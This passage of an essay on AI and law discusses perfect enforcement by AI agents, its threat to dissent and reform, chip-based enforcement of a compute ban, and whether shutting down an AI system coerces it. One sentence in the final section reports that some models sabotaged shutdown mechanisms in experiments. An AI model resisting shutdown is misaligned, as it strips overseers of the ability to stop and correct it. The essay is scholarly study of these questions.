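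One new feature of AI is that it can write a safety report on itself, which a reactor can't do. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI agents to draft, interpret and enforce laws, and most of these agents to run on a handful of underlying models. Agents that seem independent could then make the same mistakes. An official who uses a company's model to review that company's risk report may therefore get a much less independent review than she thinks. Guenther adds in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that when governments use AI to perfect laws and compliance, the regulation of AI comes to depend on AI.

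For now, AI differs from other fields in degree. Officials have often relied on technical knowledge that only the regulated industry had, and with AI they can still use several models and check the work themselves. The difference would become one of kind if no human could check the work any more.

### Machines that enforce the law

AI could also change how norms unrelated to AI are enforced. Police and tax officials have limited time, so they miss most minor offences. Kolt argues that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could make "perfect enforcement" possible for the first time, by detecting and penalising even trivial violations. These agents could watch traffic cameras, look for tax evasion or police what people write online.

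The worry is older than today's AI. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) discusses devices that their makers can change after selling them. In 2006 a court in Texas found that EchoStar's video recorders infringed a patent and ordered the company to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the boxes that customers already had. The order was on hold pending an appeal when Zittrain wrote. No court would have sent officers into millions of living rooms to seize the boxes, but EchoStar could switch off the function with a software update. Zittrain argues more generally that a rule can reach further when it becomes easier to enforce.

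Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, gave everyday examples of perfect enforcement, such as cameras that photograph cars running red lights. According to Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, she identified perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction but failed to consider them separately. Separating surveillance from prevention matters because a driver caught on camera can tell a judge that she was taking someone to hospital. If her car is built so that it cannot run the light, she has no case in which to make that argument.

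The argument that near-complete enforcement harms dissent and reform goes roughly like this:

1. Some laws are unjust or out of date, and lawmakers don't know which.
2. People often find out because some of them break a law and others see that no harm results.
3. This can happen only if the state fails to detect or punish many violations.
4. Near-complete enforcement would detect and punish them, or prevent them.
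5. Bad laws would therefore last longer.

Schneier, in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, gives the example of Minnesota, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 although its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught and jailed every gay couple, few other people in the state would have known any, and it is hard to see how opinion could have changed. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, compares lawbreaking to mutation. A species can adapt only if its members vary, and Custers argues that a legal system likewise needs some people to break its rules.

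The second premise is the weakest, because strict enforcement can also get rid of a bad law, as Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 presidential inaugural address. In the 1970s the United States briefly required that new cars not start until people fastened their seat belts. As Rich recounts, the public was so angry that Congress forbade the requirement. Similarly, the Supreme Court first declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever prosecuted anyone, and struck it down only after the convictions in *Griswold*.

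Near-complete enforcement is most likely to get a bad law repealed or struck down when the law annoys a majority or when somebody can challenge it in court. Most drivers hated the seat-belt device, but most people in Minnesota would not have noticed if the state had arrested every gay couple. If technology had made contraceptives unusable in Connecticut, nobody could have been prosecuted for using them, so no defendant could have challenged the law. Near-complete enforcement is therefore most dangerous to small, unpopular groups, and preventing violations is more dangerous than punishing them. Kolt adds that people who want to challenge a law might be punished before they can get a hearing.

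Near-complete enforcement also needs fewer people. Zittrain observes that police officers sometimes refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, and that people who help to enforce a law can slow it down or report abuses. A government that needs only a few engineers and a set of AI agents to enforce its laws loses this check. Caplan saw the same danger in lasting tyranny. It applies to companies too, since whoever controls the agents could decide which laws they enforce, as Kolt points out.

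There is also a serious case for regulation through design. Stanford CIS (2010) notes that the legal scholars Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng have favoured more of it because it is less discriminatory or more effective. A red-light camera, for example, records violations regardless of the driver's apparent ethnicity. Weak enforcement also harms people, and those who suffer most from unsolved crimes are often poor. However, Rich expects some offenders to evade any system that tries to make a crime impossible, and warns that the police may then stop looking for that crime, which would leave the most determined criminals with the least to fear.

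Cameras and locks differ from human police only in degree. The difference becomes one of kind if machines can detect an offence, judge it and impose the penalty without any person's agreement. Earlier limits on state power relied partly on the state's need to persuade many officials and citizens to cooperate, and no other field has had to replace that safeguard completely.

### Whether easier enforcement calls for narrower laws

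In the invented town, a cheap sensor made the broader ban on wood fires worth adopting. Easier enforcement can therefore justify a more demanding law, though the argument about dissent seems to imply the opposite.

A law can become harsher when enforcement improves, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose the fine for a minor traffic offence is $100 and the police catch one violation in a hundred. Someone who commits fifty violations a year pays $50 on average. If cameras catch 99 in a hundred, she pays $4,950. A legislature that thought the old burden was about right should cut the fine to about $1 or explain why it now wants a much harsher law.

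Lower penalties are not enough when a law is worded too broadly. Officers often ignore a technical violation because enforcing the rule would be silly or cruel. If machines replace officers, legislators have to write those exceptions into the law or leave a person with the power to make them. Legislators may not be able to foresee every exception, which is a good reason to leave a person with that power.

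Judges have long used limits on enforcement to restrict bad laws indirectly. Zittrain cites the law professor William Stuntz, who found that American privacy rules developed partly to make unpopular laws, such as those against heresy and sedition, harder to enforce. In Stuntz's words, "It is as if privacy protection were a proxy for something else". If technology made intrusive searches unnecessary, privacy rules would no longer serve this purpose.

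In *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, Fallon argues that this is already happening in the United States. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but according to Fallon it gives no protection against a device that reveals only illegal conduct, such as one that could detect contraband in a closed bedroom drawer. He concludes that procedural limits are no longer enough and that the law should directly protect some lawbreaking, because some of it helps morality and law develop.

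A right to break the law is hard to define, and a right to commit murder would be very odd. Zittrain accepts that there would be little reason not to wave a wand that could stop people from killing each other, and that it might be ideal to remove nuclear weapon designs from circulation completely. Custers accepts that people take rules less seriously if the gap between the rules and their enforcement grows too wide. It seems better to narrow the law itself where reasonable people dispute whether the conduct is wrong, and to enforce undisputed laws as well as permissible means allow.

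Defenders of the separation view could object that if people ought to obey a law, they had no claim to the chance of escaping detection. That is true of just laws, but legislators don't know which of their laws are just, and Hughes's activists show that dissenters are sometimes right. A mistaken law that harmed some people some of the time under patchy enforcement harms everyone it covers when enforcement is nearly complete, so lawmakers need to be surer of what they forbid.

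Suppose chips could help enforce the training ban by reporting any run above 10^24 FLOP and revealing nothing else. Critics could no longer object that enforcement exposes innocent people's data, so they would have to object to the ban itself. They might point to the weather company, whose huge model endangers nobody. A regulator could let such a case pass, but a chip that stops automatically at the threshold would halt that run too, so the ban would need an exemption that works quickly.

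If a mistake could kill everyone, deliberate lawbreaking would be a terrible way to find out whether the threshold was too strict, so a lawful way to challenge it is essential. Developers could propose supervised experiments, and scientists could publish evidence that the threshold should change. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes such challenges harder because it also restricts some of the relevant research and its publication. Better enforcement of the ban strengthens the case for leaving people free to criticize it.

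### Coercing an AI system

Switching off an AI system usually coerces people, because its owner loses income and the use of property, and its users lose a service. Shutting down a factory does the same, so AI does not differ from other fields on this point.

Kolt lists penalties that could be aimed at AI agents themselves, including disabling, modifying or destroying them and confiscating their assets. He doubts that threatening these penalties would deter an agent, whose motives may be very unlike a person's. On Nozick's account, the threat would coerce a system only if the system understood it and gave in partly to avoid the penalty. Some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, but that behaviour could come from training and does not establish that being switched off is bad for them.

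But if a system had moral standing, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake, officials would have to justify a stop order by more than the order's effects on people. They would have a reason to pause the system rather than delete it, and to keep its parameters so that someone could restart it later. They might also have to ask whether the system was responsible for the danger, as McMahan asks about people, or had only done what its developer trained it to do.

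Moral standing would not by itself make it impermissible to shut down an AI system. Animals matter for their own sake, yet most people accept that officials may kill infected poultry to stop an epidemic, provided they avoid needless suffering. But if an AI system had the standing of a person, shutting it down would differ in kind from ordinary product regulation. It could be closer to detaining or killing someone, and compensating the owner would not make up for the wrong done to the system.
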